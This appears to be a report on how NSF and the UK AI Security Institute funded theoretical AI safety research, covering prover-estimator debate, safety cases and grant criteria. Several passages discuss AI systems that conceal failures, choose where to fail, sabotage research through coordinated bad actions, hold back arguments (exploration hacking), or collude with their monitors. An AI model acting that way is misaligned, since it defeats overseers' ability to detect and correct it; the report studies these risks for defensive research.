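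The online phase exists to deal with such cases, and some of the team's other papers are relevant to it. Two use conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a margin for the next one. If a robot has made 99 predictions and takes the 90th smallest error as its margin, the next error will fall within that margin at least 90% of the time. This requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed, but the usual proof does require that the 100 errors were equally likely to come in any order. A robot's successive readings don't meet that condition, because each depends on the one before. *Single trajectory conformal prediction*, one of the two papers, is about this kind of data.

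Matni and colleagues listed five papers in early 2025. Judging by their titles, four present a guarantee or a result about how much data a method needs, and the fifth is about using pre-trained robot policies that follow instructions in ordinary language. So the validation rule did not stop this team from spending much of its effort on mathematics. The rule was easy to satisfy because the mathematics was about machines the team could also build.

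Mallon reported that the team planned to send a four-legged robot on a search-and-rescue exercise over unpredictable terrain and in changing weather. Matni also hoped to fly quadrotors outdoors under a motion-capture system. Part of the aim was to work out which data matter most for safety. Matni said that a robot learns far more about slipping from one slip than from hours of walking on flat ground, but that the field still had no quantitative theory of the difference.

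"I'm okay with losing a few robots", he told Mallon, as long as the robot eventually succeeds in its environment. That attitude is sensible for robots, and the approach depends on it. The loop improves safety if the system detects when it is in an unfamiliar situation, if a failure there is tolerable, and if surprises become rarer as engineers learn from them. Alignment researchers worry about systems for which the first two conditions may not hold, because a capable model might conceal a failure and even one failure might be unacceptable. A guarantee of this kind would therefore apply more easily to the low-stakes uses of AI in Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch than to the dangerous ones.

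### Nebraska and Augusta: a language for safety claims

Dung Hoang Tran of the University of Nebraska–Lincoln and Weiming Xiang of Augusta University set out to give engineers a better language for stating what "safe" means. They started from temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" and "eventually". An engineer can use it to write that a car must always stay two metres from any pedestrian and must eventually reach its destination. A program can check whether a model of the car meets those requirements.

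Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* proposes numerical measures of safety as well as yes-or-no answers. The numbers are useful when certainty isn't possible. If one car keeps its distance with probability 97% and another with probability 99.99%, both fail a test that demands certainty, although the first breaks the rule 300 times as often. The longer abstract on FindGrants, a grant-search site, calls the new language "probabilistic star temporal logic" and says it will also express uncertainty from the learning process. The team would then write software to verify such statements for deep neural networks and validate it on F1Tenth cars, which are small physical autonomous vehicles.

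A proposal for a new formal language, which is theory by most definitions, passed NSF's review with a plan for tests on toy-sized cars. That may offer alignment theorists only limited encouragement, because distance from a pedestrian is easy to measure. Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) say in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* that formal verification often can't deal with "semantic properties", which depend on what something means, because these usually have no analytical form. Honesty and good intentions are surely semantic properties. Workshop participants asked how a specification language could capture something as abstract as whether people *feel* safe around a system, and left the question for future research.

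The FindGrants abstract credits a partnership between NSF and Open Philanthropy. The Cornell and Georgia Tech abstract does not mention it, so the foundation may have funded only some of the awards.

### Harvard: an impossibility result

At the February 2025 meeting, Hanlin Zhang of Harvard gave a talk called "The Impossibility of Strong Watermarking". A strong watermark is one that an attacker cannot remove from an AI's output without noticeably degrading the output. If none can exist, watermarks cannot be relied on against determined cheats, though a weaker watermark like Google's may still catch people who don't try to evade detection.

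Zhang spoke in the session for the programme's own investigators, and Harvard's only project on NSF's 2023 list is the one on theory, so the talk probably came out of that award. If so, the programme left more room for negative results than the validation rule suggests. A proposal to prove an impossibility theorem would have fitted the application form badly, but Harvard had proposed to develop safeguards for generative AI, and a team with that goal can reasonably spend part of its time finding out which safeguards cannot work. Theorists with an unusual idea may have had a better chance of pursuing it inside a broader project than of getting NSF to fund it directly.

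### After the second round

The organisers also used the February 2025 meeting to bring in researchers the programme had mostly missed. They named two areas as critical to AI safety alongside the grantees' own specialities: theory that improves the guarantees a designer can give for a learning algorithm, and work on making foundation models more factual and more logical. They invited researchers in machine-learning theory and natural language processing to cover them. This is fairly good evidence that the programme had funded less learning theory than its own community wanted.

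Alur and colleagues proposed a research agenda that would combine learning theorists, formal methods researchers, builders of foundation models, and people who study how humans interact with AI. They argued that safety is a good subject for publicly funded academics because companies find it hard to make money from it and so give it a lower priority. The argument is stronger for theory than for most safety work. A company can advertise that its product passed more tests, but if it pays for a theorem about learning algorithms, its competitors benefit just as much.

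Alur and colleagues called the 2023 and 2024 competitions the "first two iterations" of the call, which suggests they thought there might be a third. NSF now lists the programme as archived, and its page doesn't direct applicants to a successor. Much of the funded work is still in progress, since the Nebraska and Augusta award runs to July 2027 and the two 2024 awards on CPS-VO's site run to September 2027.

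NSF has continued to fund related research through its general programmes. Its standing programme on robust intelligence awarded $594,753 to Kilian Weinberger at Cornell for *Controlling Generative Models*, which runs from September 2025 to August 2028. His team is developing new ways to steer what generative models produce, and the abstract lists progress in AI safety among the benefits. NSF also awarded $600,000 to Zaid Harchaoui at the University of Washington for a theoretical project, *Mathematical Frontiers of Generative AI*. He and his colleagues want to explain how the best models perform so well "despite fundamental theoretical barriers".

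A theorist who missed the safety programme could apply for grants like these, which might be less restrictive, since Harchaoui's project doesn't have to produce a safety technique. But that project studies why models succeed, and neither programme reserves money for studying when models can be trusted.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA with NSF as one of its partners. Interpretability and control are closer to alignment researchers' concerns than most of what the safety programme funded. The plan itself provided no money.

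## Why the UK AI Security Institute asked for theory

UK AISI was ready to fund a proof by itself, while NSF would fund one only alongside a plan to test it on a system. UK AISI's alignment team explained why in a research agenda in May 2025, about three months before the Alignment Project published its list of research areas. UK AISI started from the view that no known technical method is reliable for AI systems beyond roughly human level, and it doubted that experiments on weaker systems would be enough to produce one.

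### From human supervision to proofs about training

Companies train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. This works while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, but when they can't check a system's work, training rewards it for whatever convinces them. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist when the call opened, compared a human rater to an opponent of fixed strength in the board game Go, in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Reed, 2026). A Go program that trains only against one weak opponent soon learns tricks that beat that opponent, and then loses badly to anyone stronger.

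More tests don't solve this, because people can only score the tests they understand. A developer would need an argument about what the training process produces, and it would have to hold even where nobody can check the answers. UK AISI proposed to write such arguments out as safety cases, leave gaps where evidence was missing, and pay researchers to fill them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticizes researchers for writing safety cases too late, but this applies only partly to UK AISI, which was planning research for systems that did not exist yet.

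The team chose honesty as its first target partly because a dishonest system could hide whatever its overseers most needed to know. If a system was honest, people could ask it whether a plan was likely to cause harm. UK AISI also thought honesty was easier to define than other parts of alignment.

In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the team's plans, Pfau placed the team's approach between two others. One is to rely on tests alone, which can't cover every case in advance. The other is full verification, which requires a proof that a particular model gives only safe outputs on any input and seems too hard. The team's approach is to seek an *asymptotic guarantee*, a proof that a training method gives the desired behaviour in the limit of enough data, computing power or training. The developer then needs experiments to show that the actual training run came close enough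 to the limit for the proof to matter.

Nobody can directly test whether a model is honest about things people can't check. The approach replaces this question with whether training has converged. Developers can at least investigate convergence by examining the model and its training, although they don't yet have a reliable way to establish it. UK AISI expected to combine the proof with tests of behaviour and studies of models' internals.

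### A thousand failures in a million decisions

Even a successful guarantee of this kind would usually leave a small error rate ε, as in the debate safety case. If ε is 0.001 and the system makes a million decisions, the guarantee allows 1,000 failures.

How much that matters depends on where the failures occur. Suppose a mistake would be disastrous in 500 of the million decisions. If the failures are scattered at random, the expected number of disasters is 0.5, and there is a 61% chance of none. If the system chooses where to fail, it can fail in all 500 with the same error rate, because that rate allows 1,000 failures.

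A tighter guarantee helps much less against a system that chooses when to fail. Cutting ε to 0.0001 reduces the expected number of random disasters to 0.05, but a strategic system can still cause 100. Repeated checking has the same weakness. If a checker wrongly passes bad work 10% of the time and its errors are independent, three checks will all pass the same bad work in only 1 of 1,000 cases. But if the system has found a flaw that the checker always misses, repeating the check won't help.

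UK AISI therefore asked learning theorists whether anything could restrict what a system does in the remaining cases. It also wanted bounds on how bad a mistake could be, given assumptions about the adversary's power. Its examples of mistakes ranged from a typo in a hospital discharge note to recommending 100 times the right dose.

Two of the fund's seven expert advisers defended provable guarantees on similar grounds in statements that UK AISI published. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, called them appropriate where a solution "must be robust to optimization pressure", meaning that something is searching hard for its weak points. Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley thought them "absolutely fundamental" because AI is an attractive target for attackers. Her reason concerns human attackers, whom NSF had excluded from its programme. The other five advisers supported alignment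 research without mentioning proofs. One of them, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, said that a lot of work remained to make alignment's objectives concrete, which would have to happen before anyone could prove anything about them.

### What UK AISI wanted from each field

The Alignment Project arranged its research areas roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. It asked complexity theorists to find out when a weak overseer can supervise a strong AI, which was the problem closest to the team's own work. UK AISI wanted impossibility results as well as guarantees. For example, it asked for tasks on which a verifier provably can't guarantee safety, as long as they resemble tasks people want AI to do. NSF's form had little room for such results. UK AISI also asked for a proof of the "no-coincidence" conjecture. Dunbar and Aaronson had studied a version of this conjecture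 for random neural networks.

Training examples determine a model's behaviour on only a narrow range of inputs, and infinitely many functions agree on those inputs but differ elsewhere. UK AISI asked learning theorists which choices of data, architecture and training method make a model more likely to learn the functions people would want. Its questions included whether debaters have a critical learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) that guarantees they will settle into honest play, and how quickly a model forgets its safety training when developers fine-tune it for something else. UK AISI also put agent foundations under learning theory, so researchers still looking for the right definition of an agent could apply.

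UK AISI asked economists and game theorists to treat the AI as a strategic party with its own aims. It gave the example of a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. In Carroll's model, an employer who doesn't know all of a worker's options does best by paying the worker a fixed share of the output. The proof excludes sabotage by assuming that the worker can't severely harm the employer. Alignment researchers worry about sabotage, so UK AISI asked what the best arrangement would be without that assumption. It also wanted work on how much a manipulative AI would reveal if people restricted the form of its messages, and on how to stop an AI from colluding with the system that monitors it.

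The fund's website listed information theory, the mathematics of how much a message can convey, among the fields that would need to contribute. UK AISI also wanted probabilistic methods for estimating the chance of failures too rare to turn up in testing.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Debate takes up more of the list than any other method. Irving and two colleagues proposed it in 2018 and proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle very hard questions by watching two powerful AI systems argue. The debaters break the question into smaller ones, then break down one of those, and continue until they reach a point the judge can check.

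Irving told 80,000 Hours that he hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to run experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the background. She fixed several flaws in the rules but could not stop a dishonest debater from winning with a long, plausible argument that contained a mistake neither side could find. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the obfuscated arguments problem with prime numbers. Let *x* be the product of two huge primes. A dishonest debater says that *x* is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test whether *x* is prime, so they know that at least one of these claims is false. Finding a false one would require factoring *x*,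 which nobody knows how to do quickly. Under the earlier debate rules, the honest debater had to identify a false claim and so usually lost.

In the new protocol, one debater, Alice the prover, argues for an answer, while the other, Bob the estimator, only has to say how likely things are.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into subclaims, and Bob estimates probabilities for those.
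3. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn.
4. In the last round a human judges the remaining claim directly.

Alice earns a small opening reward if her answer matches a yes or no drawn at random using Bob's first probability estimate. After that, she gains whenever Bob's new estimates are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction she named, and loses if she named the wrong direction. Bob's reward is always the negative of hers.

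Bob no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is only 10 percentage points off. If she uses the same tactic in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. She can earn very little from such small errors.

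### What the theorem requires

Alice's argument has to be *stable*, which means small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, for some number *s* (ρ in the paper), if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *p*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *sp*.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. With 12 studies, eight are in favour, and the majority disappears if two of those eight are flawed. Picking the two at random gives each of the eight a 1 in 4 chance of being flawed and always overturns the conclusion, so *s* is 4. A mathematical proof with 12 steps is much more fragile, because one wrong step always ruins it. If the error is equally likely to be in any step, each has a 1 in 12 chance of being wrong, so *s* is 12.

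In one half of the theorem, if Alice can answer every subclaim truthfully and her argument is stable, her expected score is at least 1/*s*^(*d*+1) whatever Bob does, where *d* is the number of times the debate goes down a level. With *s* = 4 and *d* = 3, that is 1/256. If Bob lies early on, he must either keep lying until the human catches him or switch to the truth and contradict himself. The stakes rise by a factor of *s* in each round, so the final penalty outweighs his earlier gains.

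The other half limits a dishonest Alice. For any strategy she adopts, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / *s*^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. This Bob gives estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, so her later challenges earn almost nothing, and the opening reward pays her only for being right. An Alice who is right 90% of the time can get at most 0.9/256 plus the margin. If training brings Alice to her best strategy against a Bob who always responds well, she will have to be right almost all the time.

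Stability also makes training faster. In the old protocol, if Bob picked at random among 12 subclaims in each of three rounds, he would catch a hidden flaw about once in 12³ = 1,728 debates. With *s* = 4, the new protocol gives a useful signal after roughly 4³ = 64 debates. For the 12-step proof, *s* is 12, so training is no faster.

Bob's computing costs are the weak point. The proof gives him a circuit whose size grows in proportion to

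*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² / η²,

where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level and *n* is the length of the question. At each step the circuit may also consult Alice. With four subclaims the factor 2^(3*q*) is 4,096. With 12, as in the drug example, it is about 69 billion. The margin is also expensive. To ensure that Alice is right 99.9% of the time with *s* = 4 and *d* = 3, η has to be about 8 in 10 million, which makes 1/η² about 1.6 trillion. These are upper limits from a proof, and a real estimator might need far less. Still, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as "comparable" to Alice's, which is true in the sense that complexity theorists use but might surprise a company paying for the chips.

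The same number limits how often the assumptions can fail. For the 99.9% result, Alice must have a stable argument that she fully understands for all but about 8 in every 10 million questions.

### The open problems, and a mistake in the theorem

UK AISI listed ten problems about debate, most of them on this protocol. It asked whether anyone could remove one of the factors in how much computation Bob needs, or prove that the factor is necessary. Alice needs accurate probabilities to know which subclaim to pick, and UK AISI hoped to relax that requirement. It also wanted to bring back counterarguments and cross-examination, which the new protocol had dropped.

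A related problem was defining honesty. The theorem is about correct answers, but an honest system can be wrong, and the theorem gives no guarantee on questions that nobody can settle. UK AISI's first guess was roughly that a system is honest if no short calculation using its own abilities could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A proof about that property might need less stability and less computing power.

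UK AISI also asked whether the paper had the right definition of stability. The definition was wrong, and as a result so was the proof of the main theorem when UK AISI invited researchers to build on it in 2025. According to a footnote in the version of 23 July 2026, the error in an earlier preprint came from defining stability with conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the others. Three theorists who joined the paper later, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and repaired the mistake, and the definition now uses the separate probability of each subclaim.

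Even after the repair, the computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, because he has to keep track of every combination of true and false answers. The proof also shows only that a good Bob exists. Its method for constructing him needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it, and ordinary training would have to find him some other way.

### Where the theorem fits in the safety case

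In Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch, the theorem mainly supports the second of the four claims, that a system which plays the debate game well is mostly right. A proof about the game also helps support the first claim, that training has brought the system close to equilibrium, by showing that an equilibrium exists for debaters with limited computing power. But the theorem supports only part of the second claim. Buhl and colleagues imagine a computation, far too large to run, that expands every possible argument and counterargument and asks a human to judge every branch. The theorem is supposed to show that the trained system gives nearly the same answers as this computation, but not that those answers are true.

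They list several reasons why it might not. An experienced researcher may know that a project is a bad idea without being able to argue for it step by step. A debater could use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one branch would miss the switch. The human judges could also all make the same mistake. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence on whether arguments about AI research are usually stable, so they left that box in their diagram blank.

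They also had little to say about whether training would find the equilibrium. Their best evidence was that computers can quickly solve games of this general type when the whole game fits in a table, but debate doesn't fit in one. To test for exploration hacking, they suggested freezing Alice, continuing to train Bob against her, and checking whether her reward falls. If it doesn't, she was probably not holding back her best arguments.

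The fourth claim, that the remaining errors can't cause a disaster, depends on counting bad actions. If an agent takes 20,000 actions in a 12-hour session and ε is 0.001, it can take about 20 bad actions. If sabotaging a research paper without detection would take 50, one session isn't enough but three coordinated sessions would be, so the sketch has the company reset the data centre after each session. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't save up its errors for a single session, which only quick retraining prevents. Even then, a more capable agent might need fewer than 50 bad actions.

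### Objections and the position in 2026

Many of the theorem's assumptions are unrealistic, and stability is perhaps the most important of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that the protocol needs stability only to be useful, not to be safe. If Alice's argument is unstable, she loses, and a false argument doesn't get through. This is a good answer on safety, but a developer whose system kept rejecting correct arguments would probably switch to a less cautious method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest having a computer check mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest. That might work for a drug trial, but it would help less with a research plan that depends on one crucial judgement.

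Human error is harder to deal with. Judges' random mistakes tend to cancel out over many debates, but the system will learn to exploit a bias they all share. In a discussion under UK AISI's agenda, Irving suggested assuming that people are wrong about some unknown small fraction of questions, and having the protocol report uncertainty whenever that many errors could change the answer. For example, if one of 20 human judgements may be wrong, the system should report uncertainty about a conclusion that needs all 20 to be right, but not about one that needs only a majority when 15 agree. A commenter doubted that anyone could separate systematic errors from the rest, since in a detailed enough model every error is systematic. Irving conceded that his approach still needs a big assumption about people. In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed systematic human error among the problems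 they hoped better protocols would solve.

An asymptotic guarantee also need not specify how much training is enough. A theorem can be true but apply only after more computing than the world has, in which case it gives no reason to trust a particular model. Resolution, a non-profit that Irving and other former UK AISI researchers launched in 2026 with researchers from the group Timaeus, acknowledges this limitation. Such guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not aim to prove them for neural networks. It plans to prove results under assumptions about training, then move real training closer to those assumptions, even if they never strictly hold. The plan is reasonable, but its results would be weaker than the word "guarantee" suggests.

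Experiments can't settle the matter yet either. Irving told 80,000 Hours on 29 June 2026 that current models' accuracy drops sharply after a few turns of debate, while people can keep a debate going for hours. So researchers can't observe the long debates that the theory describes. Irving also said that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that none of the oversight methods in use had a proof that it would work at scale, even in a toy setting. The corrected paper, dated about three weeks later, makes an advance in a toy setting, but its theorem guarantees an honest debater a win only when her argument is stable.

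### Recruiting theorists

UK AISI had a second reason for asking for theory, which would hold even if debate failed. It thought that too few theorists were working on alignment, and that the problems it already knew about could occupy ten times as many. Most of these problems don't depend on one another, so many people could work on them at once without understanding the whole safety case. Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, told users of the proof-checking language Lean that a core theme of the fund was bringing in more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other theory, including people who had never worked on safety.

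The Alignment Project also said it had deliberately picked areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Irving's account of the AI companies supports this. He told 80,000 Hours that they do hardly any theory because they have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work. He thinks they may be right to expect experiments to keep working, but that somebody should also bet on the alternative.

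However, the areas listed as underrated were also the ones UK AISI's staff knew best. Irving had helped to invent debate and was an author of the theorem that the call asked others to improve. The Alignment Project acknowledged that some areas had more detail because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them, and said this did not make them more important. The best defence of the list probably comes from the commenter under the agenda, who did not expect debate to work but still thought that many of the smaller problems would be useful to people with other approaches.

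The mistake in the debate paper is some evidence for the recruiting argument, because complexity theorists from outside the original team found it. Some of their funding came from other funders covered in this report. Li credits Aaronson's grant from Coefficient Giving, and Xun credits an NSF-supported institute.

By 2026 Irving was putting less weight on recruitment. He described UK AISI's approach as a bet on building up the field, and Resolution's as a shift towards machines. Computers can check proofs, so he expects AI to speed up theory more than experiments. Resolution pointed out that AI had recently disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. If AI systems can prove theorems cheaply, a funder has less reason to pay people to do it, though it may still have to pay people to decide what is worth proving. The error in the debate theorem came from a bad definition,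 and Resolution suspects that choosing good definitions is the hardest part of mathematics. It says that current models lack the best researchers' judgement about which definitions to choose.

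## How the Alignment Project chose its projects

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million and closed applications six weeks later. It offered between £50,000 and £1 million per project and would consider more. The £15 million could have paid for 15 projects at £1 million each or 300 at £50,000 each. UK AISI didn't set a target number of projects because it didn't know how much good applicants would need.

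### Where the money came from

The first backers included public bodies such as ARIA, UK Research and Innovation and Canada's AI Safety Institute. They also included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and two smaller private funders, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. According to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), the support included £5 million in Amazon cloud credits, which most theorists have little use for. If the £15 million included these credits, only about £10 million was left for salaries, the main cost of theoretical research.

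The fund was still large for the field, at £15 million, or about $20 million at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new backers added £12 million in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money. Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and three private funders also joined. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wanted to support "conceptual approaches that can be pursued outside of frontier labs". Much theory fits that description because it doesn't require a frontier company's computers. But OpenAI announced its grant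 when UK AISI was already naming the winners, so the company probably had no influence on what the call asked for.

### How an application moved through the fund

Applicants began with an *expression of interest*, a short first-stage form. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed them 500 words for the problem and their approach, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. NSF had given its applicants 15 pages. Applicants to the Alignment Project could also list five earlier pieces of work. In 500 words, a theorist can state an open problem and explain why it matters but can do little to show that a proof is feasible, so the list of earlier work probably mattered a lot.

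*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a collection of UK AISI's answers to applicants, describes the rest of the process. Staff first checked that each applicant was eligible. The Research Sponsors, who are UK AISI researchers, then judged the quality of the proposals. UK AISI had planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline. It received more than 800 applications, so keeping to that plan would have meant assessing about 115 a day, including the weekend.

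Each shortlisted applicant then spent three or four weeks improving a full proposal with a Research Sponsor. The sponsor could comment on the scope, methods, risks and budget, and checked the final draft against the fund's standards. UK AISI said this work also sharpened the applicants' theory of change. This probably helped theorists more than it helped most other applicants. An economist may know how to prove that a contract gives a worker no reason to cheat, but not what a company can observe about a language model during training. A sponsor who knows this could tell the economist which assumptions to change before a reviewer objects to them.

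Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and a Selection Board made the decisions. Sponsors had no vote at this stage. UK AISI kept them off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias", since a sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal will tend to want it to win.

The independent panel, however, saw only the 101 proposals that UK AISI's researchers had shortlisted. Roughly 19 out of 20 rejections happened before the panel stage. Shortlisting by UK AISI may have helped theorists, because it wanted more of them in the field, but it would have most helped those working on problems its researchers already recognised as important. Rejected applicants received no individual feedback, so a theorist who failed at the first stage could not find out whether the theory was the reason.

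### The five criteria

UK AISI published five criteria for expressions of interest, and an application had to pass all of them.

| Criterion | What the applicant had to show |
|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem, and a contribution to the fund's research priorities |
| Feasibility | Clear objectives and methods, and a realistic plan for the time and budget |
| Innovation | Originality beyond "incremental improvements" |
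| Actionability | Clear, tangible outputs and a route to impact |
| Capacity | A team with the expertise and track record to deliver, and a reasonable budget |

The Alignment Project's rule that a proposal must pass every criterion disadvantages ambitious theory. Suppose reviewers score five criteria out of 5, and the pass mark is 3. A proposal to prove an important conjecture gets 5 on four criteria and 2 on feasibility, for an average of 4.4. A proposal for a competent but unexciting experiment gets 3 on everything. A funder that averaged the scores would choose the first proposal, but under the Alignment Project's rule only the second could be funded.

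Reviewers could reach different judgments about whether a theoretical project was feasible, depending on which result they expected from it. A theorist can't promise to prove an open conjecture, but she can usually promise something less. She might plan to prove a special case first, then look for counterexamples to the general statement, and attempt the full theorem last. If she has a 10% chance of proving the full theorem and an 80% chance of some useful partial result, her plan looks hopeless to a reviewer who expects the theorem and quite safe to one who would accept the partial result. UK AISI asked applicants to consider risks and how to reduce them, which gave theorists a place to explain this kind of plan.

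The innovation criterion didn't fit all of UK AISI's own requests. In its list of open problems, UK AISI asked whether anyone could remove one factor from the amount of computation its debate protocol needs. That would be valuable, but it would be an incremental improvement to an existing theorem. Reviewers who knew the list would presumably not have held that against a proposal.

The actionability criterion was less of an obstacle for theorists than its name suggests. UK AISI wanted applicants to explain how findings would be "disseminated, shared with key stakeholders, and/or applied in practice", and the "and/or" suggests that a plan to publish could be enough. Research papers also counted as deliverables, so a theorist could offer only a paper, whereas NSF would have required a plan for validating the result on a system. Applicants were also supposed to consider the needs of industry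 or regulators, which is fairly easy for someone studying how to oversee an AI model and much harder for someone in agent foundations.

The capacity criterion conflicted with the aim of recruiting newcomers. UK AISI invited people who were "just beginning to explore" alignment, but told career changers that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. It also refused to fund training, because it expected teams to already have the skills they needed. A software engineer who had taught himself the mathematics would have had a much weaker case than an established complexity theorist, who could probably point to her record in complexity theory.

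Eligibility was broader than at NSF. Universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply, and UK AISI offered to match independent researchers with an organisation that would manage the grant. PhD students could take part but couldn't lead a project unless their university employed them. Companies might receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the business, but this is of little use to theorists because their work rarely earns the return investors expect.

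### "No preference; both are viable"

On the day the fund opened, UK AISI said it had "no preference" between theoretical and empirical studies and that "both are viable." It also said it did not favour projects with immediate impact over those with longer-term effects. These answers gave theory a better formal position than it had in NSF's call. UK AISI had been less cautious in its own research agenda, where it said that the field had too few theorists.

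UK AISI was less neutral later, at a webinar in August, when someone asked which of the five criteria mattered most for the shortlist. It replied that it judged applications as a whole, but that those most likely to succeed would clearly show "relevance, feasibility, and practical impact" while being sound and novel. Theorists have more trouble than experimenters showing feasibility and practical impact.

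The recommended project lengths also suited experiments better than theory. UK AISI advised 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly and 6 to 24 months for projects in the wider fund, though these were not strict limits. Theoretical work often takes longer than six months, even when it repairs an existing result. For example, the corrected version of UK AISI's debate theorem appeared about a year after the fund opened, so a researcher with a six-month grant to extend the theorem might have finished before learning that its central definition was wrong.

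The short duration may have had more to do with the government's financial year than with any view of research. UK AISI planned to announce decisions by 19 November 2025, a little over four months before the financial year ended on 31 March. UK AISI didn't give this as the reason, but it said it could accommodate a later start if a project needed to fall in "a future financial year".

The Alignment Project paid grants monthly in arrears, after researchers had submitted reports on agreed milestones. A university can easily pay a professor's salary and claim it back, but a two-person non-profit that spends £15,000 a month would have to cover at least the first month's costs from its reserves. UK AISI would consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

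Milestones are awkward for theorists, who may have little to report until a proof works. If a project couldn't be completed, UK AISI might end the funding or ask for part of it back "unless valid reasons are provided". It didn't say whether a conjecture turning out to be false was a valid reason. At the end of the grant, UK AISI staff would check whether the project had achieved all the agreed outcomes. A careful theorist would therefore promise to investigate *whether* a statement is true rather than to prove it, since a counterexample would then count as success.

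UK AISI probably did not design the Alignment Project's payment rules with theory in mind. UK AISI's *Grants* describes an earlier scheme, the Challenge Fund of March 2025, which paid up to £200,000 for work on problems such as cyber-attacks and AI misuse. The Challenge Fund had the same two stages, the same help from Research Sponsors, and nearly the same wording on monthly payments and milestones. NSF's validation rule may also have come from an older programme. In both cases, theorists had to deal with rules that officials had apparently first written for other kinds of research.

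Each backer could also score applications by its own criteria, so UK AISI's answer about theory did not bind the others. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR committed $1 million to four projects, at up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Amii (2026), the research institute where two of the winners work, said that their grants were for one year and could be extended by another. Funding all four projects at the maximum for two years would cost $1.32 million, which is more than CIFAR committed. All four grants went to holders of CIFAR's own research chairs in AI. That may have been one of its criteria, in which case an independent Canadian theorist could not have won one of these grants.

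### Who won

The 800-plus applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 (at most 12.6%), and the fund chose 60 of those (59%), so at most 7.5% of applications succeeded. The winning projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

These totals can't show whether the fund really had no preference between theory and experiments. Checking that would require a success rate for each, and UK AISI's announcement doesn't break down applicants or winners this way. It says only that the projects cover fields "like mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and more".

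The table below covers eight of the 60 projects and classifies each by its main product. "Theory" means a model, definition or theorem; "method" means a new technique or system; and "experiment" means measurements and the tools for making them.

| Project leaders | Main product | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) | Theory | Incentives and information for controlling AI |
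| Benjamin Van Roy (Stanford) | Theory | How training can produce a dangerous system |
| John Duchi (Stanford) | Theory (probably) | Data needed to learn people's preferences |
| Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | Method | A more predictable training algorithm |
| LawZero | Method | An AI system designed to be safe |
| Linglong Kong (Amii) | Method | Correcting misaligned behaviour by further training |
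| Bei Jiang (Amii) | Method | Estimating rare failures |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping (ELLIS Institute) | Experiment | Whether models know they are being tested |

UK AISI or the winners' own institutions chose to publicise these eight, so they are not a random sample, and the share of theory among them can't be used to estimate its share among all the winning projects. The announcements don't include a count of all the theoretical projects. Making one would require the full list of winners, which UK AISI's announcement links to.

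### Economists on what an AI should remember

Bergemann and Morris work on mechanism design and information design, the study of how rules, incentives and the distribution of information affect what people do. They plan to apply both to AI systems. One part of the project models how a system adapts to its user's preferences over time. Another concerns "memory design". A company can decide what its AI system remembers, which an employer can't do with a worker, and this may give the company a way to control the system's behaviour.

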